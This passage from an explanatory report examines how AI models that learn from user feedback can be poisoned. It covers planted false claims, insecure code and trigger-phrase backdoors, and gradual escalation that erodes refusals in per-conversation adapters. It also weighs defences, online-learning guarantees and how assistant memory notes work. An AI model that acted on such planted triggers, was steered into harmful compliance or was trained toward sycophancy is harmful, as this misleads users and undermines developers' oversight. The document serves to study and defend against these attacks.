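The model chose the false financial news 34% of the time without any poisoned ratings. Adding 100 poisoned ratings raised that rate by 39 percentage points, even though clean ratings outnumbered them a hundred to one. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same after the attacks, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the attacks.

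The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. When asked open-ended questions about the invented animal or the financial news, it gave the same answers as before training, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Few products would receive that much poisoned feedback. The 51–65% result therefore applies to a model forced to choose between two statements. Most people who asked a chatbot about the animal would still have been told that it doesn't exist.

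DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, was also more resistant. The model chose the false statement in 11% of two-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51–65%.

The insecure code is more worrying, because it appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict a fact it has learned. The code also works, so a programmer may not notice that it lacks the check.

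These experiments simulated the feedback logs instead of attacking a live product. In a separate test, the prompts produced false replies in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, 47% with a small Qwen model and 68% with Zephyr. Commercial services may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

Products that train a reward model first may amplify an attack. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group by adding poisoned pairs to two preference datasets, at 1% and about 5% of their size. The reward model then strongly favoured such replies, and one round of training the model with it at least doubled their frequency in most cases. But these attackers wrote the replies as well as the ratings, which users can't do with a thumbs button.

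### Why the number can matter more than the share

Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback can't cancel poisoned ratings because the poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes in unrelated ones. A language model has many behaviours, and a rating for a pasta recipe hardly affects its answers about the stock market. In the one-number model used earlier to explain order effects, by contrast, 10,000 honest ratings would outweigh 100 poisoned ones, because every correction moves the same number.

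For example, suppose each poisoned rating adds 0.02 to the log-odds of a false answer, and each ordinary rating adds or subtracts 0.002 at random. A hundred poisoned ratings add 2, enough to raise a probability of 34% to 79%. The changes from 10,000 ordinary ratings typically add up to only $0.002 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.2$. A million ordinary ratings would typically produce a change as large as the attack's, but it would be as likely to lower the probability of the false answer as to raise it.

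Honest ratings on the same question do offset the attack. If each subtracts 0.02, a hundred of them cancel it completely. The attackers' share of ratings therefore still matters, but only among ratings that affect the same behaviour. Many honest ratings would offset a false claim about a popular phone, but there might be none to offset one about a small local firm, just as little legitimate mail contained the rare word in the spam filter example.

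The calculation also assumes that more feedback means more training steps. If a developer always takes the same number of steps and averages more ratings at each step, each rating has less effect and dilution works better.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, offer the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid the same number of poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016%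 of its data.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to carry out harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Ordinary users have less power than these attackers did, because the attackers wrote the training text themselves, including the harmful answers. The attackers also benefited from using trigger phrases that almost nobody else uses, since clean data contain hardly anything that would train the model to ignore them. A planted claim about a real company, by contrast, has to compete with what the model has already learned and with honest ratings. The work of Souly and colleagues makes the result of Hillel and colleagues more plausible,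 but because of these differences, a developer can't take 250 as the number of thumbs-ups that would corrupt a chatbot.

Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. If a product keeps learning from ratings, an attacker who spreads them over several weeks may therefore do better than one who sends them all in an afternoon. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, so an attacker might need to keep sending ratings to maintain the effect.

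### Steering a model within one conversation

Some experimental systems train an adapter during the conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, examined one that trains on each user message right after answering it. The training makes the words of the message more probable, which is meant to fit the model to the topic. It doesn't use ratings or the model's replies, so a user can change the weights without correcting anything.

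The researchers prepared 100 sequences of 12 messages. Each began with a harmless request and moved in small steps towards a harmful one. The system trained on the first 11 messages and then answered the twelfth. A frozen copy of the same model received the same messages without any training. This comparison is essential, because gradual escalation can wear down a model through the conversation alone. The table gives harmful compliance rates for a single reply, and for the chance that at least one of ten replies complied:

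| Model | Frozen, one reply | Adapting, one reply | Frozen, ten replies | Adapting, ten replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, adapting raised compliance by 13 points for one reply and by 22.25 points for ten. For the two Qwen models, the conversation alone caused most of the total rise in compliance. For Llama and Gemma, adapting more than doubled the compliance rate over ten replies.

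To test whether the training text mattered, Feng and colleagues kept the conversations but trained the adapter on something else: harmless messages about the same topic, harmful messages about another topic, or unrelated harmless instructions. Each replacement removed most of the increase. Shuffling the first 11 messages lowered compliance in both the adapting and frozen models, but the adapting models still complied more often. Adapting did not consistently increase the success of two other attacks, which led up to the harmful request through harmless-looking messages.

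The effect was also narrow. Without the conversation history, an adapted Qwen3-8B complied with the harmful request from its own session 8% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. It complied with requests from the other sessions 2.1% of the time. The system discards the adapter when the conversation ends, so the attacker weakens only their own copy of the model. Feng and colleagues didn't test a service that keeps such adapters or merges them into shared weights, where the attack could affect other users.

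A separate safety model that read the messages flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, usually around the sixth or seventh message. A detector that looked for suspicious changes in the adapted model caught none of the 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. These results favour checking messages before the system trains on them. But Feng and colleagues tested the safety model only on attacks, so they don't show how often it would interrupt a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist planning a murder scene.

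### Limits on accounts and identity checks

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one account can contribute. Bursztein recommends either capping the number of examples from each user or giving each further report less weight. With a cap of five ratings, an attacker who needs 100 has to run 20 accounts. If an account's $n$-th rating has a weight of $1/n$ instead, 100 ratings from one account count for about 5, while 100 spread evenly over 20 accounts count for about 46. Either way, the attacker's main cost becomes the price of accounts. Bursztein writes that the widespread use of such limits is a major reason why black markets for accounts thrive.

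Caps are still worth having because they stop a lone user with one account, but they also restrict sincere users who have a lot to report. A blind user who relies on an assistant to describe pictures may find more faults in a week than most users find in a year. If a product has 20 users who speak a small language, a cap of five corrections per user allows only 100 for the whole language. Limits on internet addresses, which Bursztein also mentions, can restrict everyone who shares a connection at a school or library.

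Identity checks make it harder for one person to submit ratings from many accounts. A developer can count ratings only from people who have confirmed a phone number, a payment card or an official document. This also excludes people who don't have these things, and people with good reasons to hide their names, such as those asking about violence at home or critics of an authoritarian government.

Identity checks also don't stop a crowd of real people. In 2017, according to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to bring down the CNN app's rating in app stores. If the same people had rated a chatbot's replies instead, many of them could have passed an identity check.

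### Robust averaging and troll detection

Robust averaging, for example using the median instead of the mean, limits the influence of extreme feedback, whoever sends it. If 90 users want no change and 10 attackers each push a setting up by 10 units, the mean rises by 1 and the median stays at 0. But the median also stays at 0 if the 10 are people with dyslexia who want much shorter sentences. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two groups differently. Theorems on corrupted feedback put bounds on the damage attackers can do, but they don't provide a way to tell attackers from users with unusual needs.

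Robust averaging can make a model more sycophantic. In an earlier example, a few strong objections to dangerous agreement outweighed many mild votes for flattery. The median log-odds value is not affected by those objections and is +0.41, so a developer who used it would train the model to agree. Robust averaging also fails on obscure subjects where only the attackers send ratings, because the median then comes from their ratings.

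Troll detection is meant to identify the people who give bad feedback. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several methods for Meta. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users, half of them honest and half trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 31% without any filter. Dropping suspicious labels one by one reduced it to 19%. The best method also used each user's record to drop all labels from the worst users, which reduced the error rate to 12%. With perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong, the error rate would have been 8%.

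A user's record helps because trolls tend to repeat their behaviour. But 46% of the labels that the best method removed were correct, and when there were no trolls, the method raised the error from 4% to 5%. The experiments were small, with about 200 messages for training and ten per user.

All the methods failed against "gaslight trolls", who send only subtly unsafe messages and always label them safe. Without a filter, the error rate was 21%, and the method that had worked best against ordinary trolls raised it to 28%. Ju and colleagues think one reason is the lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages. An attacker who plants a claim about an obscure subject would have the same advantage.

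These filters treat disagreement with a model's predictions as a sign of bad faith, so they can wrongly exclude sincere minorities. For example, members of a group may use a word among themselves that most outsiders consider an insult. If they keep marking it as harmless, the filter may remove them as trolls, and the next model will learn only the outsiders' view. A filter that compares everyone with one overall average could also penalise people for the features they use. *CharacterFlywheel* found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A developer could reduce these mistakes by having people review a sample of the removed ratings and by comparing removal rates across languages and kinds of use.

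Nelson and colleagues tried judging the feedback instead of the user. Their program trained a small filter with and without each new email, and rejected any email that clearly lowered accuracy on known mail. In a small test, it rejected every email stuffed with dictionary words without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against emails designed to block one particular future message, because the known mail contained nothing similar. The poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments would probably pass such a test, since they left the model's general ability unchanged. The test may also reject a sincere correction that lowers the score on questions written for other users.

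Developers could also look for signs of a particular attack. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the prompts contained the false statement that the model then repeated, so a developer could ignore ratings for replies that mostly copy the prompt. That would also discard feedback from people who ask an assistant to proofread or reformat their own text. Looking for suspicious replies is less promising, since Baumgärtner and colleagues found detection ineffective because their poisoned replies closely resembled normal ones.

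### Keeping a user's updates to that user

A developer can give each user a separate adapter so that honest and hostile users don't compete to influence the same model. An attacker's ratings then can't change anyone else's copy of the model, no matter how many accounts the attacker controls. This is the strongest protection for other users, as long as the developer never trains the shared model on the same feedback. Attackers can still make their own copies less safe, as Feng and colleagues showed for single sessions, so the developer also has to test or screen individual adapters.

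Keeping each user's corrections separate slightly reduces everyone's influence, because their corrections no longer help other users. If a patient with a rare disease corrects a wrong dose, the next patient still gets the wrong dose. This harms people from small groups most, because the shared model starts out worse for them and each new user has to repeat the same corrections. Someone who uses the assistant twice a year may never make enough corrections to fix the errors they see.

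A developer could copy a correction into the shared model once enough separate users have made it. A threshold of 50 users would stop a campaign with 20 accounts, but it would also exclude corrections from any group with fewer than 50 members, even when they are right.

For facts, code and safety, checking a correction is better than counting the people who support it. Bursztein recommends assessing whether user reports are genuine and combining them with other signals before they lead to penalties. The same approach would suit a chatbot. One patient's report of a wrong dose could correct the model if a pharmacist confirmed the mistake, while a thousand thumbs-ups for an invented animal would have no effect. Checking takes more work than counting and requires people who know the subject, who are hardest to find for small languages and rare diseases. It also can't settle questions of taste,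 where an adapter for each user makes more sense.

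## What online learning theory guarantees

Unlike account limits and troll filters, online learning theory, the mathematics of learning from a stream, doesn't depend on guesses about who sends feedback. Its best-known result holds even if an opponent picks every correction. But that result limits only the average loss while the model learns, not the faults of the final model, and its proof needs other assumptions that language models mostly violate.

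### Regret and how to keep it low

Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes learning as a game with $T$ rounds. In round $t$:

1. The learner chooses a setting $x_t$ from an allowed set.
2. The opponent reveals a loss function $\ell_t$, which gives the loss for every setting the learner could have chosen.
3. The learner pays $\ell_t(x_t)$ and updates its setting.

A spam filter's setting is its list of word weights, and each labelled email supplies a loss function. When a model learns from its users, its weights are the setting and each correction supplies a loss function.

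No learner can guarantee a low total loss, because the opponent can send corrections that no setting satisfies. The theory therefore uses *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed setting in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(x_t) - \min_u \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(u)$$

If a learner's total loss over 100 rounds is 30 and the best fixed setting's would have been 25, the regret is 5, or 0.05 per round. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

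The standard method is online gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per round:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t - \eta g_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of $\ell_t$ at $x_t$, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest allowed setting if the step has left the allowed set. The guarantee requires *convex* losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two allowed settings and $G$ the largest size of a gradient. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves that, with a suitable step size,

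$$\text{Regret}_T \le DG\sqrt{T}$$

The proof follows the learner's distance from the best fixed setting, $u$. For a convex loss, the learner's extra loss in a round is at most $g_t \cdot (x_t - u)$. Expanding the square of the distance after a step gives

$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(x_t-u) + \eta^2G^2$$

So whenever the learner does worse than $u$, the step pulls it towards $u$, apart from an overshoot of at most $\eta^2G^2$. Adding up all the rounds cancels every distance except the first and last, which leaves

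$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

A smaller step size $\eta$ increases the first term because the learner makes slower progress, but it reduces the second because the learner overshoots less. Setting $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ makes the two terms equal, and they add up to $DG\sqrt{T}$.

Suppose the setting in the one-number model of answer length ranges from −1 to +1, and the loss is half the squared distance to a target in that range. Then $D$ and $G$ are both 2, so regret is at most 40 after 100 corrections (0.4 per correction) and at most 400 after 10,000 (0.04 per correction).

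The proof does not depend on the order of the corrections. The opponent may even look at the learner's current setting before choosing the next loss. Hazan also shows that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If a coin toss decides whether each loss is $x$ or $-x$, every learner's total loss is zero on average. But after 10,000 tosses, one side has typically come up about 80 more times than the other, so the best setting in hindsight has a total loss below zero.

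Retraining from scratch on all past corrections can do much worse. *Online Learning* gives an example with settings between −1 and 1, where the losses are $-0.5x$, then $x$, $-x$, $x$ and so on. Retraining picks the setting with the lowest total loss so far, which alternates between 1 and −1 and is always the worst choice for the next round. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while a fixed setting of 0 loses nothing. With squared losses, the same strategy predicts the average of the past targets, and it works well. If the targets lie between 0 and 1, its regret is at most $4 + 4\ln T$, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds.

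#### A low average loss can hide a bad final model

The earlier stream had 50 corrections towards +1 and 50 towards −1, with steps of 0.1 starting from 0. The best fixed setting for this stream is 0, which gives a total loss of 50, or 0.50 per correction.

| Order | Learner's total loss | Regret | Final setting | Final setting's average loss on all 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All +1, then all −1 | 13.1 | −36.9 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
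| Alternating, −1 last | 55.4 | 5.4 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

Both orders stay within the limit of 40. Regret is much lower with the blocks because the learner adapts to each one in turn, but the final model is twice as bad on the whole set of corrections. A method can therefore have low regret without solving the problem of order dependence.

If the corrections are independent draws from a population that doesn't change, online learning theory gives a guarantee for a model suitable for release. Hazan proves that a model using the average of the settings from all rounds has an expected loss within $3DG/(2\sqrt{T})$ of the best possible. In the example with $D = G = 2$, this bound is 0.06 after 10,000 corrections. The result applies to the averaged model, not to the last version.

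Regret also covers only what the corrections measure, so a model can lose its refusals without adding anything to its regret.

### Following users whose preferences change

The best fixed setting is a poor standard when users' wishes change. *Dynamic regret* instead compares the learner with a sequence of settings $u_1, \dots, u_T$, such as the best one for each week. The guarantee then depends on how far that sequence moves. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) restates a standard bound for gradient descent with constant steps:

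$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big[\ell_t(x_t) - \ell_t(u_t)\big] \le \frac{5D^2}{2\eta}P + \frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

where $P$ is 1 plus the total distance between successive settings, and $D$ is at least 1. More movement makes the first term larger, so the best step size grows with $\sqrt{P}$.

A developer doesn't know $P$, the total distance the target will move, in advance. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) gives an algorithm that works without this value. It runs several learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that do well. Apart from constant factors, its dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$, which is the best rate possible. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 100 if the target never moves and 1,000 if it moves a total distance of 99. If the target moves by 1 every round, the bound is about 10,000, which is as large as the number of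 rounds, so the guarantee is worthless.

The one-number model shows what the step size trades off. Let the users' true target move by 0.01 per correction, while each correction misses it by a random error with standard deviation 1. In the long run, the model lags behind the target and also wobbles around its own path:

| Step size | Lag | Wobble | Combined error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
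| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The best step size here is about 0.07. If the target did not move, the smallest of the four step sizes would be best. A developer therefore has to estimate how fast users' wishes change before choosing a step size, and noisy corrections make that estimate difficult.

The best constant step size also depends on the length of the stream. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) gives a bound for constant steps tuned to the wrong number of rounds. If a developer tunes them for 10,000 corrections and the product receives a million, the bound is about five times what correct tuning would give. Steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$ avoid this problem for a fixed target, but they make the learner slower to follow later changes.

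### When some of the feedback is false

A user who rates a detailed answer doesn't reveal how they would have rated a short one. Theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after slot machines. The learner chooses one of $K$ options and sees only that option's reward. Standard algorithms try every option a few times and then mostly use the best. If an option's average reward is $\Delta$ below the best option's, trying it adds only about $(\log T)/\Delta$ to total regret.

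This efficiency makes the algorithms vulnerable to false feedback. According to *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), falsifying roughly the first $\log T$ rewards can make an algorithm drop the best option permanently. The paper measures the total corruption by $C$, the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's reward. Its solution runs several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. The slower copies use only a small random sample of rounds, so they receive little of the false feedback, and they can override the faster ones.

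Regret then grows in proportion to $C$. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced this regret with an algorithm that never permanently drops an option. It works in stages and uses only the previous stage's data to decide how often to try each option, so false feedback early on can't do lasting damage.

For two answer styles with a gap of 0.1 and $C = 100$, the part of the bound that depends on $C$ falls from about 2,000 lost approvals to 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But those constants are large. For a million replies and a 5% chance of failure, the first stage of Gupta and colleagues' algorithm takes about 18,000 replies, split evenly between the two styles.

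*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to comparisons between two responses, when an opponent can flip up to $C$ of the labels.

#### Why an attack can cost so little

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict these results. It proves that an attacker can make two popular algorithms choose a bad option almost every time, while changing the rewards over $T$ rounds by a total that grows only as $\log T$. In one simulation, an algorithm chose the worse of two options 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, and 6 times without the attack.

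The difference is when the attacker acts. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the earlier guarantees hold only if the attacker alters rewards before seeing the learner's choice. In the simulation, the attacker sees the choice first and alters the reward only when the learner picks an option other than the attacker's target.

Suppose again that users approve of 60% of detailed replies and 50% of short ones, and that an attacker wants short replies. The attacker lowers the average rating of detailed replies by 0.2 to make them look worse. A program that already prefers short replies might show a random style with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. It then shows a detailed reply only about 5 times in 10,000 rounds and 7 times in a million. An attacker who sees which style was shown before acting only has to alter those ratings, by a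 total of about 1 over 10,000 rounds. An attacker who has to act before knowing which style the program will show must lower the rating for detailed replies in every round, by a total of 2,000. The first attacker's actual total is somewhat higher, because that attacker also has to mislead the program at the start and allow for chance.

Wang and colleagues draw on the general result that, if an algorithm's regret is $R$ without an attack, changes to its feedback totaling roughly $R$ are enough to make its regret grow in proportion to $T$. A learner that stops trying bad options sooner can therefore be misled with smaller total changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can also steer algorithms built to handle losses chosen by an adversary, using total changes that grow more slowly than $T$. The attacker makes the target option look best in the altered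 feedback, and the low-regret guarantee then ensures that the learner chooses it.

Ordinary users fall between the two kinds of attacker because they see a reply before they rate it but can't change other people's ratings. In the example, a group that always rejects detailed replies and approves short ones needs just over 9% of the ratings to reverse the order of the two styles. That is far more than in the attack that needed only five altered ratings.

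### Why users may exaggerate

Users who aren't hostile may still misreport to get more influence. Suppose five people want answers of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 words, and the system uses the average, 50. The person who wants 80 can ask for 230, which raises the average to 80.

Exaggerating doesn't change the median, which is also 50, and asking for fewer than 50 words could only lower it. If everyone prefers an answer length closer to their own ideal, nobody gains by lying when the median is used. *Online Learning* notes that the average is the best fixed guess under squared loss and a median is the best under absolute loss. Under squared loss, a more extreme request pulls harder on the model, while under absolute loss all requests on the same side of the model's guess pull equally hard.

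Preference training is similarly vulnerable to people who misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that standard reward learning can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for rank. With three responses, the best gets 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0. If three people rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. But if the first group falsely ranks B last, as A, C, B, then A wins with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4.

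A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, really cares about.

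Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method, one in which raters can't gain by lying, can in the worst case achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, where $k$ is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is 1%. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. More data can't raise this limit, because it comes from the voting problem rather than noise in the data.

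The paper then proposes a compromise method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. It chooses the policy that does best under a cautious reading of the uncertainty. This leaves raters little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and of comparisons per rater grow.

The compromise depends on strong conditions. The developer must be able to adjust each feature of an answer independently, but more detailed answers are usually longer. One part of the error grows with $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant, but most chatbot users rate very little.

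*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a method for crowd workers who give feedback repeatedly. It is meant to give honest workers more influence or payment over time, while average regret falls to zero. The method suits a paid workforce better than anonymous users who may never come back.

### Convexity and a known loss

A language model's loss is not convex in its weights. Multiplying two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to make a loss nonconvex, and adapters also multiply weights. If the product should be 1, then $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ both fit perfectly. With a convex loss, every setting between them would also fit perfectly, but at the midpoint, $a=b=0$, the product is wrong. The gradient there is zero, so training would stay there. Without convexity, a gradient step may lead away from the best setting, and the proof of the regret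 bound no longer works.

The limits on distances and gradients are easier to meet, since a developer can cap both. A developer can also recover convexity by limiting the learner to choosing how often to use each of several finished models. The learner's expected loss is then a weighted average of the models' losses, which is convex. Hazan calls this learning from expert advice. It can guarantee performance close to that of the best model available, but it can't improve any of the models.

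The game also assumes that the learner finds out the true loss. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training with a reward model optimises only a learned substitute for what people want.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward and the policy are learned together, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$ if the objective includes a KL penalty. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) bounds this regret by a constant under stricter conditions.

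Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some existing methods collect comparisons that are not informative enough, and that the regret of these methods can grow in proportion to $T$ over extremely long periods. Li and Yan's own method has regret of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ when the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1.

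All these results measure regret against the reward that explains people's preferences, so they offer no protection if those preferences favour flattery.

### When a model's outputs change later corrections

Regret compares the learner with a fixed setting that faces the same losses. But if users react to what the model wrote earlier, a different model would have faced different losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) give an extreme example in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. If the learner's first choice is a particular option, every choice loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every choice loses nothing. After the bad first choice, all options are equally bad, so ordinary regret is zero even though a different first choice would have avoided all the losses. The same would happen if a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice on the first day and that person gave every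 later reply a thumbs-down.

*Policy regret* compares the learner with what would have happened if it had used the fixed choice from the beginning, including people's reactions to it. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep average policy regret low against every opponent with an unlimited memory. If losses depend only on the current choice and the last $m$ choices, a simple change helps. The learner keeps each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds and then updates once, using the average loss. For an algorithm with ordinary regret of $\sqrt{T}$, policy regret is at most

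$$\sqrt{T\tau} + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

With a million rounds, blocks of 100 and a memory of one round, this is about 20,100, or 2% of the rounds. With a memory of ten rounds, it is about 11%. This supports keeping a model version in use long enough for reactions to the previous one to fade. It helps little if users remember a bad answer for months, or if early users determine what later users see.

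*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) introduced a theory of the same problem over repeated retraining. Each deployed model influences the next batch of data, and the developer fits a new model to that batch. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Suppose users want, on average, a level of detail of $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ is the current model's level and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly users get used to what they see. Without the model's influence, they would want a level of 1. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, repeated retraining moves the model's level to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it settles at 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the level settles at 10, and with $\varepsilon = 1.1$, it grows without limit. A stable model can therefore be far from what users would have wanted on their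 own.

The general theorem, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) presents it, guarantees that retraining reaches a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient changes as the model or the data change. Both are 1 in the example. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, a stronger condition than convexity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends guarantees to some convex losses without that curvature, but a language model's loss is not convex in its weights.

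Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) offers a more hopeful result for strong influence. If part of what the model must predict doesn't depend on the model, suitably regularised retraining moves towards the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence. In the example with $\varepsilon = 1.1$, halving the result of every retraining makes the level settle at about 1.1 from any starting point, instead of growing forever. Hardt applies the idea to language models trained on model-generated text. For models trained on user approval, though, the part that doesn't depend on the model may include users' preference for agreement.

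## Storing corrections as notes instead of retraining

Most of the problems so far come from changing a model's weights, which stay fixed if a program saves corrections as notes. If $m$ stands for the notes and $x$ for the user's prompt, the probability of a response $y$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m, x)$$

and only $m$ changes over time. Deleting the notes brings back the original model, so this method avoids the catastrophic forgetting that training causes. But users deal with the model and its notes together, and that combination can still drift and still depend on the order of corrections.

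### How assistants write and delete notes

In 2024, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's first notes, called "saved memories", which the model wrote during a chat, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that these notes tended to go out of date. A background process now uses many past chats to revise a summary, for example by changing a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore into one about a past trip. Claude saves notes by topic during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version kept one summary and updated it every 24 hours.

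Coding agents keep similar notes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes text files in which Claude Code records what it learns from a programmer's corrections. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the main file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, and it opens other files when it needs them. A correction past that limit has no effect unless the agent looks for it. GitHub's Copilot saves notes by calling a tool. In an example from GitHub (2026), it reviews a change that updates the same version number in three files, and can then save a note that the three must match. Some notes are private to one user, while others are visible to everyone who contributes to a code repository (GitHub, 2026).

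Deleting a note can take several steps. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. Claude's notes also outlast the chats they came from. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, if a user asks Copilot to forget a note stored online, Copilot only downvotes it, and the user has to delete it in GitHub's settings.

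Notes are much easier to control than weights. A user who finds "prefers agreement" in a note can delete it. Private notes also keep hostile users from changing anyone else's assistant. And because the model itself stays fixed, a developer can always compare its answers to the same question with and without the notes.

These advantages have limits. ChatGPT's summary leaves out some of the information the system can use, and the sources listed under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also train its models on chats and remembered information unless the user turns this off, so one user's notes may affect others.

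### "Be brief" and "explain fully"

Suppose a user asks for help with an email and says "be brief". On another day, the same user asks about a tax form and says "explain fully". The table shows what four simple programs might store:

| Method | "Be brief" came first | "Explain fully" came first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both notes | Be brief. Explain fully. | Explain fully. Be brief. |
| Replace the old note | Explain fully. | Be brief. |
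| Add to a summary | Wants brief answers, sometimes full explanations. | Wants full explanations, sometimes brief answers. |
| Record the task as well | Brief emails; full explanations of tax. | Full explanations of tax; brief emails. |

Replacing the old note gives the latest correction all the weight, like a step size of 1 in the one-number model. The summary has a primacy effect instead, because the first correction became the rule and the second an exception. If the program later shortens the summary to a single preference, it will probably drop the exception. The same two corrections would then leave the note "wants brief answers" in one order and "wants full explanations" in the other.

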